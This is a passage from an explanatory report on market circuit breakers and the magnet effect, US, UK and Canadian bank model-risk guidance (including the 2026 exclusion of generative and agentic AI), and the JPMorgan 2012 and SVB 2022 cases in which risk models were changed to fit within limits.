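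Each change corrected a problem with the version before it. The 1997 thresholds were fixed numbers of points, so they soon represented smaller percentage falls as share prices rose. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 4.54% was enough to halt trading for half an hour. When the market reopened, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second halt closed the market for the day. The exchanges then set thresholds so high that the flash crash of 6 May 2010 did not reach them. The Dow was down about 9% at worst that day, and even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the halt at that level did not apply after 14:30.

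### 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after falls in other countries. Limit up–limit down produced 1,278 trading pauses that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mainly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade on an exchange like shares. These products paused about three times each on average, and the other 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

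Arbitrage normally keeps an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings. If a fund holds $100 of shares but trades at $90, a trader can buy the fund, short the shares it holds and make $10 when the prices converge. To do this, the trader must know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them.

That morning, nearly half of the shares that ETFs held did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, partly because of the exchange's own safeguards. Traders who could not price or hedge a fund had good reason to stop buying it. SEC chair Mary Jo White said some of these products had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets (Markets Media, *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*).

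Delays in trading the underlying shares cannot be the whole explanation. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index was also extremely volatile, even though all the shares listed on Nasdaq had opened on time. Still, the episode exposed a weakness in halting securities one at a time. Many prices depend on one another, so a pause that protects one security can leave traders unable to price another.

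### China's four-day circuit breaker

A market-wide halt avoids this problem by stopping all trading at once. China introduced one in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in its stock market the previous summer. A 5% move in the main index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

The index fell by 7% on 4 January, the first day the rule applied, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to calm the market and that they made prices slower to adjust to news.

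The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the first halt, investors knew that a small further fall would halt trading until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a reason to sell immediately. US exchanges had a similar problem in 1997, and many in the industry later thought that the closeness of their two thresholds and the prospect of an early close had added to the selling.

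### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the theory that an approaching halt speeds up selling. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, simply having the breaker in place generally lowers share prices, and it makes them more volatile as they near the threshold.

Investors cannot adjust their positions during a halt. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares on $25 million of capital. While the market is open, the fund can sell as prices fall to avoid losing all its capital. But if bad news during a halt lowers the reopening price by more than 25%, the fund is bankrupt. A cautious manager will therefore reduce the position before the halt. If many managers do this together, the price must fall far enough to attract new buyers, which brings the halt closer.

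Some of this acceleration would occur even if nobody knew about the halt. Suppose an index moves at random, with no trend and a standard deviation σ of 1% an hour. The chance that it falls by a further d at some point in the next hour is about

2Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two percentage points above the threshold, the chance of a halt is about 5%, and one point above it, 32%. This increase is pure arithmetic. In a true magnet effect, σ itself rises because the halt is near. If σ doubles to 2%, the chance at one point rises from 32% to 62%.

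To test their model, Chen and his co-authors measured how far the US market was from its next threshold, using trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, summarises the results. As the market neared a threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. Volatility rose most steeply close to the threshold.

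These results fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation. The market is close to a threshold only after a large fall, and large falls make markets volatile with or without a circuit breaker. Data near the threshold are also very scarce. According to the MWCB Working Group, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days between the introduction of limit up–limit down and early 2021, all of them between 9 and 18 March 2020. A better test would use equally large falls after 15:25, when a 7% fall no longer stops trading, but such days are extremely rare.

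There is some further evidence from China, where individual shares have daily price limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied shares that rose to their upper limit while the rest of the market was collapsing. On one measure, the pull of the limit was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. This is closer to a real test because a general panic would not explain buying, but it covers only a small group of unusual shares.

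### The four US halts of March 2020

Before the pandemic, the US market-wide trading halt had taken effect on only one day, in 1997. In March 2020, 7% falls in the S&P 500 triggered it on four days within a ten-day period.

| Date | Start of the 15-minute halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 09:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 09:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 09:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
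| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The mechanism worked as designed. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The futures market was slower to stop because staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to halt trading manually after hearing about the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded.

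It is less clear that the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to calm the market, since prices became steadier after trading resumed. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, likewise found that they relieved pressure on the market. But the members of both groups run these halts, and prices usually steady after the first few minutes of trading anyway. On 16 March, trading stopped one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 stocks had completed their opening auctions. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, said in IFLR's *PRIMER* that most of the halts were "totally unnecessary", because overnight trading and the opening auctions already give investors time to find a price.

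The MWCB Working Group also argued that there was no magnet effect. On 11 March the index fell by 6.07% but turned back before reaching the first threshold at 7%. On the four days with a halt, it kept falling afterwards but never reached the second threshold at 13%, even when it was less than one percentage point away. In 2016 an SEC advisory committee had recommended a first threshold of around 10%, citing the Chinese experience. The one person who served on both the committee and the working group now agreed that 7% was fine.

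Three of the four halts provide little evidence about the magnet effect, because they came within six minutes of the opening and left traders almost no time to rush to sell beforehand. The halt on 18 March is a better test. The market took more than two hours to fall to the threshold, and just before the halt, the number of shares available at the best prices was similar to January's for most types of security. That is hard to reconcile with a strong magnet effect, but it is only one day. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it neared the threshold in March 2020, and he took this to suggest that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

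A magnet effect seems likely where thresholds are tight and close together, as in China, but the evidence that it matters at the current US thresholds is weak. Chen recommends setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility and looking for direct signs of disorder, rather than relying only on the size of the fall. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches the related theoretical conclusion that a halt triggered by high volatility attracts prices less than one triggered by a price level. Similarly, a chain of stop orders, rather than a fixed price level, triggered the five-second futures pause during the flash crash.

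US exchanges kept their thresholds but changed some details. Since October 2020, index futures have reopened five minutes before shares do after a halt, so that share traders have a price to guide them. A 2022 SEC release describes further changes to the New York Stock Exchange's rule, which now requires the exchange to join every industry-wide test and help produce an analysis after any halt.

### Repeated halts in 2025 and 2026

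In April 2025, new US tariffs pushed down share prices worldwide. Japan's exchange stopped trading in Nikkei 225 futures for ten minutes after they fell more than 8%, according to Fidelity's *Japan's Nikkei Futures Halted, Hang Seng Crashes 8.8% As Global Market Rout*.

South Korea has since used its controls far more often. Its market-wide circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the main share index, stays down by more than 8% for one minute. The breaker halted trading only six times before 2026, then five more times by June of that year, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). The tenth halt of the year came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

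South Korea also has a control, called a sidecar, that applies only to program trading. If futures on the KOSPI 200 index fall by at least 5% for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading in KOSPI shares for five minutes while other trading continues. It did so on two consecutive trading days in November 2026 (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). The sidecar is a useful precedent for proposals to halt AI agents, but *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports growing doubts in South Korea about whether it remains effective.

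A volatile market reaches a fixed threshold more often, so frequent halts don't prove that a circuit breaker has failed. But a 20-minute halt cannot remove the reasons why investors have to sell. In July 2026 the South Korean authorities turned to one of those reasons, leveraged ETFs, which aim to multiply the daily return on a stock or an index. They planned to limit how much of a small investor's portfolio could go into these funds and to make trading them more expensive, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026).

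Like the leveraged funds described earlier, a leveraged ETF has to sell after a fall to restore its ratio. For example, a fund that promises twice the daily return on a share and has $100 million of investors' money holds a $200 million position. It must sell $10 million of that position after a 5% fall in the share, and $20 million after a 10% fall. A cap on the funds' size makes these sales smaller, while a trading halt can only delay them.

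## Bank rules on model risk, from 2011 to 2026

Trading halts and kill switches limit the damage once a system has started to fail. Bank supervisors have also tried to make banks find a model's faults before they rely on it. For fifteen years the main US document on this was a 21-page text about model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017.

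In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter and looser text that leaves out the newest kinds of AI.

### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. VaR and credit-scoring models qualified. The inputs could include expert judgement, but the output had to be quantitative.

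The agencies saw two main sources of model risk. A model may contain errors in its theory, data or code, or a bank may misuse a sound model, for example by applying it to a new product or continuing to use it after the market has changed.

The agencies' main remedy was effective challenge, meaning critical review of a model by people with the competence, independence and authority to force changes. The agencies did not expect a model's users to challenge it enough themselves. Traders have little reason to question a model that makes their results look good, and they may conclude from those results that the model is safe.

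Reviewers were to validate each model before its first use and keep checking it afterwards. Validation had three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the theory, assumptions and data suit the model's purpose, and how the model behaves with extreme inputs.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the code and data feeds work as designed, whether conditions have changed, and how the results compare with those of other models.
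- **Outcomes analysis:** whether the model's predictions match what happened. The VaR backtest is an example.

Each bank also had to keep an inventory of all its models, including those in development or recently retired. The board of directors had to make sure that total model risk stayed within its tolerance, while senior managers ran the system and reported to the board. Internal auditors checked that validation had taken place on time, that the inventory was complete, and that the reviewers were skilled enough and had enough standing to be heard. They did not repeat the validation themselves.

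### One credit-scoring model, from development to retirement

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the chance that a personal loan will default within a year. The developers write down this purpose and fit an equation to the bank's past loans:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = −4 + 0.03D + 0.5M

Here p is the probability of default, D is the applicant's debt payments as a percentage of income, and M is the number of payments missed in the past two years. For an applicant with D = 30 and no missed payments, p is 4.3%. One missed payment raises it to 6.9%. The bank plans to lend when p is below 6%.

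The model is then examined by reviewers who did not build it and will not use it. They find that raising D from 30 to 40 increases p from 4.3% to 5.7%, which seems reasonable. But they also find that the data include few self-employed borrowers and no loans from a recession. They approve the model for salaried applicants only, and the inventory records this restriction, the source of the data, the people responsible and the date of the next review.

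Once the model is in use, the bank tracks overrides, which are cases where staff depart from the model's output. Suppose loan officers lend to 500 applicants the model rejected. The model predicted that 8% of them would default, but only 3% do. The officers probably know something relevant that the model leaves out, so it may need revision.

Outcomes analysis takes longer, because the bank has to wait a year to see which loans default. (Missed payments in the first few months give an early warning.) Suppose the model predicts 400 defaults among 10,000 loans, and 520 occur. If n loans each default with probability p, and any two defaults have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of defaults is

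np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If defaults are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is about 20 defaults, so an excess of 120 is six standard deviations and the model is almost certainly wrong. If ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 197, and an excess of 120 is unremarkable. Borrowers share an economy, so ρ is unlikely to be exactly zero. Reviewers may therefore be unable to tell from one year of defaults whether the model is wrong or the year was unusually bad.

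If the bank decides to build a new model, it runs the old and new ones side by side and compares both with actual defaults. The new model goes through validation too. After switching to it, the bank keeps the old one in the inventory for a time, listed as retired, so that reviewers and auditors can see what the bank used and why it stopped.

### What changed on 17 April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) kept the main ideas of the 2011 guidance. Banks should still subject their models to effective challenge, validate them in the same three ways and keep an inventory. The table shows what the agencies loosened.

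| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any method that fits the definition | Only complex methods, and not simple arithmetic or rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| Which banks | All that the issuing agencies supervised, with less effort at banks that use few models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year for every model | No fixed interval |
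| Reviewers | Generally people with no role in building or using the model | "Sufficient independence", with more weight on the quality of the review than on the bank's organisation |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible for the framework | No specific duties |
| Internal audit | A detailed list of checks | A general duty to judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective |

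The agencies expect the guidance to be relevant to some banks below the $30 billion threshold too, if their models are numerous and complex or their business is unusual. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

The agencies also wrote that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote keeps their power to act against violations of the law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. So an examiner who finds an unvalidated model can't object simply because the bank departed from the guidance, but would have to show that the practice was unsafe or illegal.

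The 2026 text omits two points from the 2011 text that matter in light of 2007–2008. The 2011 text told banks to test models in conditions "outside the range of ordinary expectations" and warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in calm periods. The 2026 text does ask banks to test models on data from other periods and to watch for changes in market conditions, but a bank could do both using only data from calm years.

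The narrower definition excludes less than it might seem to. Knight Capital's order router and the selling algorithm of May 2010 followed fixed rules and produced orders, not estimates, so neither would clearly have counted as a model under the 2011 definition either. The change is clearer for spreadsheets, which the 2011 guidance described as particularly prone to model risk. The new guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, but it would still cover a complex risk model that runs on spreadsheets, like the one involved in JPMorgan's 2012 loss.

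The agencies also now ask less of banks that buy models. In 2011 they told banks to require the vendor to show how it had built and tested the model, and to have a plan in case the vendor withdrew it. In the new text they acknowledge that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods. Banks should still try to understand the model's design and data, compare its predictions with outcomes, and document any adjustments they make. The agencies removed the contingency plan from the vendor section, although outside suppliers provide more than half of the highly material AI systems in the 2026 UK survey.

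The four US agencies that supervise banks and credit unions are revising their separate rules on suppliers. They proposed new guidance in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), and extended the comment period in November.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

A footnote in the April guidance excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The only reason the agencies give is that these models "are novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance's scope. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that only estimates defaults.

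In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text, the agencies promised a public request for information about model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. They said it would come "in the near future", but it does not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

Meanwhile, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

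On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The OCC calls them "Super Intelligence", a term that a presidential order had introduced a month earlier to replace "AI" in government use. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

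The OCC's supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence creates no new expectations for banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some model risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems, with adjustments for models that change often or give different answers to the same question.

### The case for the change and the case against it

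Supporters of the change could point to industry feedback, reported by Orrick, that examiners and banks had applied the old guidance more prescriptively than the agencies intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had already told small banks they did not have to validate every model each year. A bank that must review 300 models annually has less time for the ten that could cause serious losses, so it makes sense to concentrate on those.

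There is also an argument for leaving out generative AI. Many of its uses never fitted the old definition of a model, because a summary of a loan file is not a quantitative estimate. Detailed rules might have gone out of date within months, and the OCC calls its November framework a "living document" for this reason.

Critics object that the agencies removed the old guidance without replacing it with anything for AI. Banks must now settle many questions about AI on their own, especially about agents, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to take the opposite approach to the banking agencies. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has also urged regulators to drop recent limits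 on supervisory criticism of banks, citing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Harker (2026) was less worried, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners could use tools they already have.

The case for fewer routine reviews is stronger than the case for the exclusion. Novelty is a reason to write general principles instead of detailed rules, but the April text already consisted of general principles. Under that text, a model's risk increases with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. By that standard, the excluded systems are among those that most need review. The OCC was also able to write sixteen sections of advice on them less than seven months later.

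### The UK and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles for banks (SS1/23) in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output and does not exclude AI, so a language model can fall within it. The principles also suggest considering how explainable a model is when judging its complexity.

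Canada's Guideline E-23 is more explicit, naming AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The country's financial supervisor published the final version in September 2025. It covers insurers as well as banks and is due to take effect in May 2027.

If a bank uses a language model to summarise loan files, the US guidance on models therefore does not cover it, the UK's might, and Canada's will from 2027. The UK and Canadian texts also set out what supervisors expect, whereas the US agencies have said they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from their guidance. British and Canadian banks do not necessarily manage AI better, since general principles can be hard to apply to a system whose developer keeps its data secret.

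### Does validation reduce losses?

Neither US text estimates how much money validation has saved. The agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback instead, so the evidence is mainly individual cases.

Goldman Sachs is an encouraging example, because it cut its mortgage exposure after investigating a run of losses above its value-at-risk (VaR) estimates. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should identify and justify any substitute data, so reviewers following it at UBS would have asked why the bank was using price data from corporate bonds to judge mortgage tranches. But UBS had considered harsher assumptions and rejected them as unrealistic, so the reviewers might also have needed the authority to overrule the business.

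Other cases show how a review can fail. Knight's annual reviews mostly confirmed that existing controls worked, and JPMorgan's own reviewers approved the flawed VaR model behind its 2012 loss. Supervisors had approved many of the VaR models that failed together in 2007.

Comparing banks would not easily settle the question, because banks that validate their models well are probably better managed in other ways too. The FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance six years after the other two agencies, so researchers could compare the banks it supervises with the rest, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. Nobody can observe a loss that validation prevented. The agencies suggested judging reviewers' influence by how often their findings led to changes in models, but that would not show whether the changes made the bank safer.

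The new $30 billion threshold could provide a better test. If banks just below it cut back on validation while those just above it do not, researchers could compare the two groups' later losses. But few banks are near the threshold, and neither group has to follow the guidance.

Validation probably catches coding errors, unsuitable data and use of a model outside its purpose, since reviewers can check for these directly. There is much less reason to expect it to catch an error that appears only in conditions nobody has data on.

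### Many banks, each validated separately

Both US texts deal with the models of one bank at a time, so even full compliance would not address the risk that models at different banks fail together. Both include guidance on aggregate model risk within a bank, including the risk that several of its models share the same assumptions or data. The 2026 text mentions similar models at two different banks, but only to point out that they may present different risks.

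If 40 banks buy the same credit model and each checks it against its own loans from good years, the model can pass all 40 checks without anyone testing its assumptions about recessions, a gap the VaR backtest also had.

Validation could make banks' errors more alike. The 2011 guidance told reviewers to check that the choices behind a model were consistent with published research and "sound industry practice", and to compare its results with those of other models, such as ones from vendors or industry groups. Both checks help find mistakes at a single bank, but they also encourage banks to adopt the same methods.

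The earlier formula shows how this could make the system less safe. Suppose 50 banks' errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.1. The variance of their average error is 0.9/50 + 0.1 = 0.118. Then suppose validation reduces each bank's variance to 0.7 but raises the correlation to 0.4, because more banks copy the standard model. The variance of the average error becomes 0.7 × (0.6/50 + 0.4) = 0.288, more than twice as high, even though each bank's own error variance has fallen by 30%.

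These figures are invented, and the effect could be the opposite. If reviewers at many banks had independently questioned the mortgage ratings before 2007, they would have made the banks' errors less alike. The 2011 guidance also warned banks not to be too reassured when a model's results closely matched another model's.

A supervisor could learn more by combining banks' model inventories. The 2011 guidance suggested that these list the source of each model's inputs and any other models it depends on, so combining them would help show how many banks rely on the same vendor or data. But neither US text provides for this, and the 2026 version no longer specifies what an inventory should contain. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it gives banks no reason to list the systems that depend on a few developers.

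## JPMorgan in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2022: changing the model instead of the risk

The 2011 guidance was in force when JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) each exceeded a risk limit and responded by changing the model that measured the risk. Both banks had limits in writing, committees to enforce them and staff whose job was to question models. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 but still made a profit that year, while SVB failed in March 2023.

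### JPMorgan's new VaR model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. A few of its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

Two reports from 2013 explain what happened. A task force of JPMorgan managers published the first in January, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March. The title refers to the London Whale, other traders' nickname for one of the CIO's traders. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the bank's report an "inside job" because its view of chief executive Jamie Dimon was "consistent with the conclusions he himself has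 reached". That is a reason to distrust the bank's verdict on senior managers, but its account of the model is more credible because it embarrasses the bank and the Senate report supports its main facts.

On 16 January 2012, the portfolio's growth pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit on one-day 95% VaR, and the bank stayed over it for four days. Dimon approved a temporary increase to $140 million. Staff told him they expected the CIO's improved model to be in use by the end of the month.

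The new model took effect in late January and cut the CIO's reported VaR overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The traders had not reduced their positions, and they added to them over the next two months.

The man who built the model had never built a VaR model before, and he reported to the trader who had asked for it. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was not part of the CIO, noticed this and considered it prone to error. The group approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process, but the CIO never did. The group also asked for only limited backtesting and did not analyse the results properly. The CIO had pressed the group to finish quickly because of the breach, and the task force thought this may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook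 the flaws they saw.

### The spreadsheet error

To estimate volatility, the model needed the relative change in certain rates from one day to the next, including estimates of how likely companies were to default. The modeller meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

Intended: (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

Actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

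The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every calculated change was half its true size. The table shows this for a rate that starts at 100 and moves over four days.

| Day | Rate | Change | Intended result | Spreadsheet's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | +4 | +3.9% | +2.0% |
| 2 | 98 | −6 | −5.9% | −3.0% |
| 3 | 103 | +5 | +5.0% | +2.5% |
| 4 | 99 | −4 | −4.0% | −2.0% |
| Volatility | | | 4.8% | 2.4% |

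Suppose a desk loses $1 million for each 1% move in this rate. With normally distributed changes, its 95% VaR should be 1.645 × 4.8 = $7.9 million, but the spreadsheet gives $3.9 million. Under a $5 million limit, the desk should be selling, but it appears to have room to increase its position by more than a quarter.

The error is hard to spot in the results because each result has the right sign and the largest moves still fall on the right days. More data would not help, since the spreadsheet halves every observation. A backtest should reveal the error quickly. Half of a correct 95% VaR is only 0.82 standard deviations, so losses would exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in twenty. Over 60 trading days, that is about 12 exceptions instead of three.

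The error may not explain the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million. The task force thought the error had probably halved measured volatility, but could not say how much it had lowered VaR, because it may not have affected every instrument and other parts of the calculation partly offset it.

A backtest also needs accurate profit and loss figures. The CIO's traders had valued some of their positions too favourably, and the bank later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. Understated losses would have made the new model look better than it was.

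In May 2012, JPMorgan went back to the old model and corrected the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from the $67 million it had reported to investors in April to $129 million. By the end of the year, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

The new VaR model was only partly to blame, because it removed one obstacle to a larger position while managers ignored several others. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. In late February, another of the bank's measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and the CIO's senior market risk officer dismissed the result as "garbage".

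### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of that money into long-term government-backed bonds. These bonds carry almost no risk of default, but their prices fall when interest rates rise.

The bank measured this risk by its economic value of equity (EVE), the present value of what it owned minus the present value of what it owed. Each month it estimated how far EVE would fall if interest rates rose suddenly. For a rise of one percentage point, its policy set an inner limit of 8% and an outer limit of 10% on that fall, according to an FDIC court filing summarised in bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023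 review records that the bank had broken its long-term limits on and off since 2017.

The estimate depends heavily on how long depositors will leave their money in the bank. A deposit that pays little interest is a cheap loan to the bank. When market rates rise, that loan becomes more valuable to the bank, and the gain is larger the longer the loan will last. This gain offsets some of the loss on the bonds.

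Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of deposits and an EVE of $10 billion. Its assets have a duration of four years, which means that they lose about 4% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point. The same rise reduces the present value of the deposits by their own duration, so

Fall in EVE = (4 × $100 billion − D × $90 billion) × 1%

where D is the assumed duration of the deposits.

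| Assumption about deposits | Loss on assets | Gain on deposits | Fall in EVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 2.5 years | $4 billion | $2.25 billion | 17.5% |
| D = 4 years | $4 billion | $3.6 billion | 4% |
| D = 0 (depositors leave at once) | $4 billion | 0 | 40% |

The bonds and depositors are the same in both rows, but a bank with SVB's limits would be far over those limits in the first row and comfortably within them in the second.

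SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022. The FDIC alleges that the bank, at the chief financial officer's insistence, raised its assumption about how long deposits would stay from 5.5 years to 12, and that the two responsible committees did not object. The measured risk fell and the bank was briefly back within its limits, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* notes that "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet". The bank was adding risk. It began removing its hedges against rising rates in March and had removed them all by July. Rates kept rising, customers moved money out of accounts that paid no interest, and EVE breached its limits again.

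This may not have been the first such change. In *Juice the Profits*, the economist Romer quoted a *Washington Post* report in which two former employees said executives changed the model's assumptions after a warning, despite the concerns of some staff. The former employees linked the change to a strategy that began in 2020.

SVB made similar changes to its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank has enough cash for a period of heavy withdrawals. At the end of August 2022, the test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. In October, managers changed two assumptions, which reduced the modelled need for cash by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why. Bloomberg Law reported that the bank then left EVE out of its last annual report without explanation, after disclosing it for a decade.

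### Why a limit puts pressure on the measure

Staff have no reason to change a risk measure that nobody acts on. Once the measure is tied to a limit, a high reading means they must sell a position they like, buy a hedge that reduces profit or explain themselves to a committee. Changing an assumption behind the measure may be much easier. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control.

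Senior managers' pay at SVB depended on short-term earnings and the return on the bank's shares. It did not depend on risk measures. According to the FDIC's filing, when the bank sold hedges in March 2022, the chief financial officer told the chair of the board that the sale would bring in about $55 million of gains and raise the year's interest income by close to $19 million.

Choosing a model for its low estimate can bias a risk measure even when everyone is honest. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million, and five reasonable, unbiased models each estimate it with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of $20 million. If the traders choose the model with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about $77 million. They can defend their choice sincerely because each model is reasonable.

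Discussing SVB, GARP (2023), a professional association for risk managers, similarly argued that if a bank must use a single model, someone has to choose it, and it is unrealistic to expect that person to be disinterested.

The timing of model reviews can introduce the same bias. If a bank re-examines its model only after a breach, it will correct many errors that made risk look too high and few that made it look too low. Even if each correction is right, the measured risk will drift downwards.

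### Were the new models better?

Both banks had technical reasons for their changes. CIO staff thought the old VaR model was too conservative, and the Basel Committee's 2009 reforms gave the bank a reason to develop a new one. SVB relied on a consultant's study and its own analysis. No contract fixes how long a depositor will stay, so any bank has to make an assumption, and a bank with loyal customers might reasonably choose a long one. If a model overstates risk, the bank should change it, even if a breach drew attention to the problem.

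JPMorgan's argument may have been right in principle. The worst known fault was in the spreadsheet rather than the theory, and a correctly built version might have been an improvement. But the bank had no good evidence that its new model was better. It backtested the model only briefly and abandoned it after little more than three months.

SVB had a weaker case for its change. The Federal Reserve called the change poorly supported because most of the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data on them, and depositors tend to move their money sooner when rates are rising quickly. It also found that SVB did not backtest its interest-rate models. By November 2022, another of these models had predicted that interest income would rise, but it fell.

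According to the FDIC, SVB's staff gave the board's risk committee a report in January 2022 that listed "managing EVE sensitivity through deposit modeling" as a way to mitigate interest-rate risk. A better deposit model could have shown that the risk was smaller than the bank had thought, but it couldn't have reduced the risk.

These details come from one side of a lawsuit. In October 2025 a judge allowed the FDIC's case against the former executives and directors to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025). Four months later, a court ruled that the former officers could be held to an ordinary negligence standard, as Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) reported. Neither ruling settled whether the allegations are true. But the Federal Reserve's findings are enough to reject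 the idea that SVB's change was an ordinary technical improvement.

### What was missing from effective challenge

JPMorgan's main weakness was a lack of independence. The Model Review Group was formally separate from the CIO, had the authority to withhold approval, and was competent enough to see that the spreadsheets were a problem. But it set its timetable around the CIO's breach and accepted a promise to fix the spreadsheets instead of an actual fix. Competence was the second weakness, since a more careful reading of a longer backtest could have exposed the error. Independence was weaker still inside the CIO, whose risk committee met infrequently and had no regular attendees from outside the unit.

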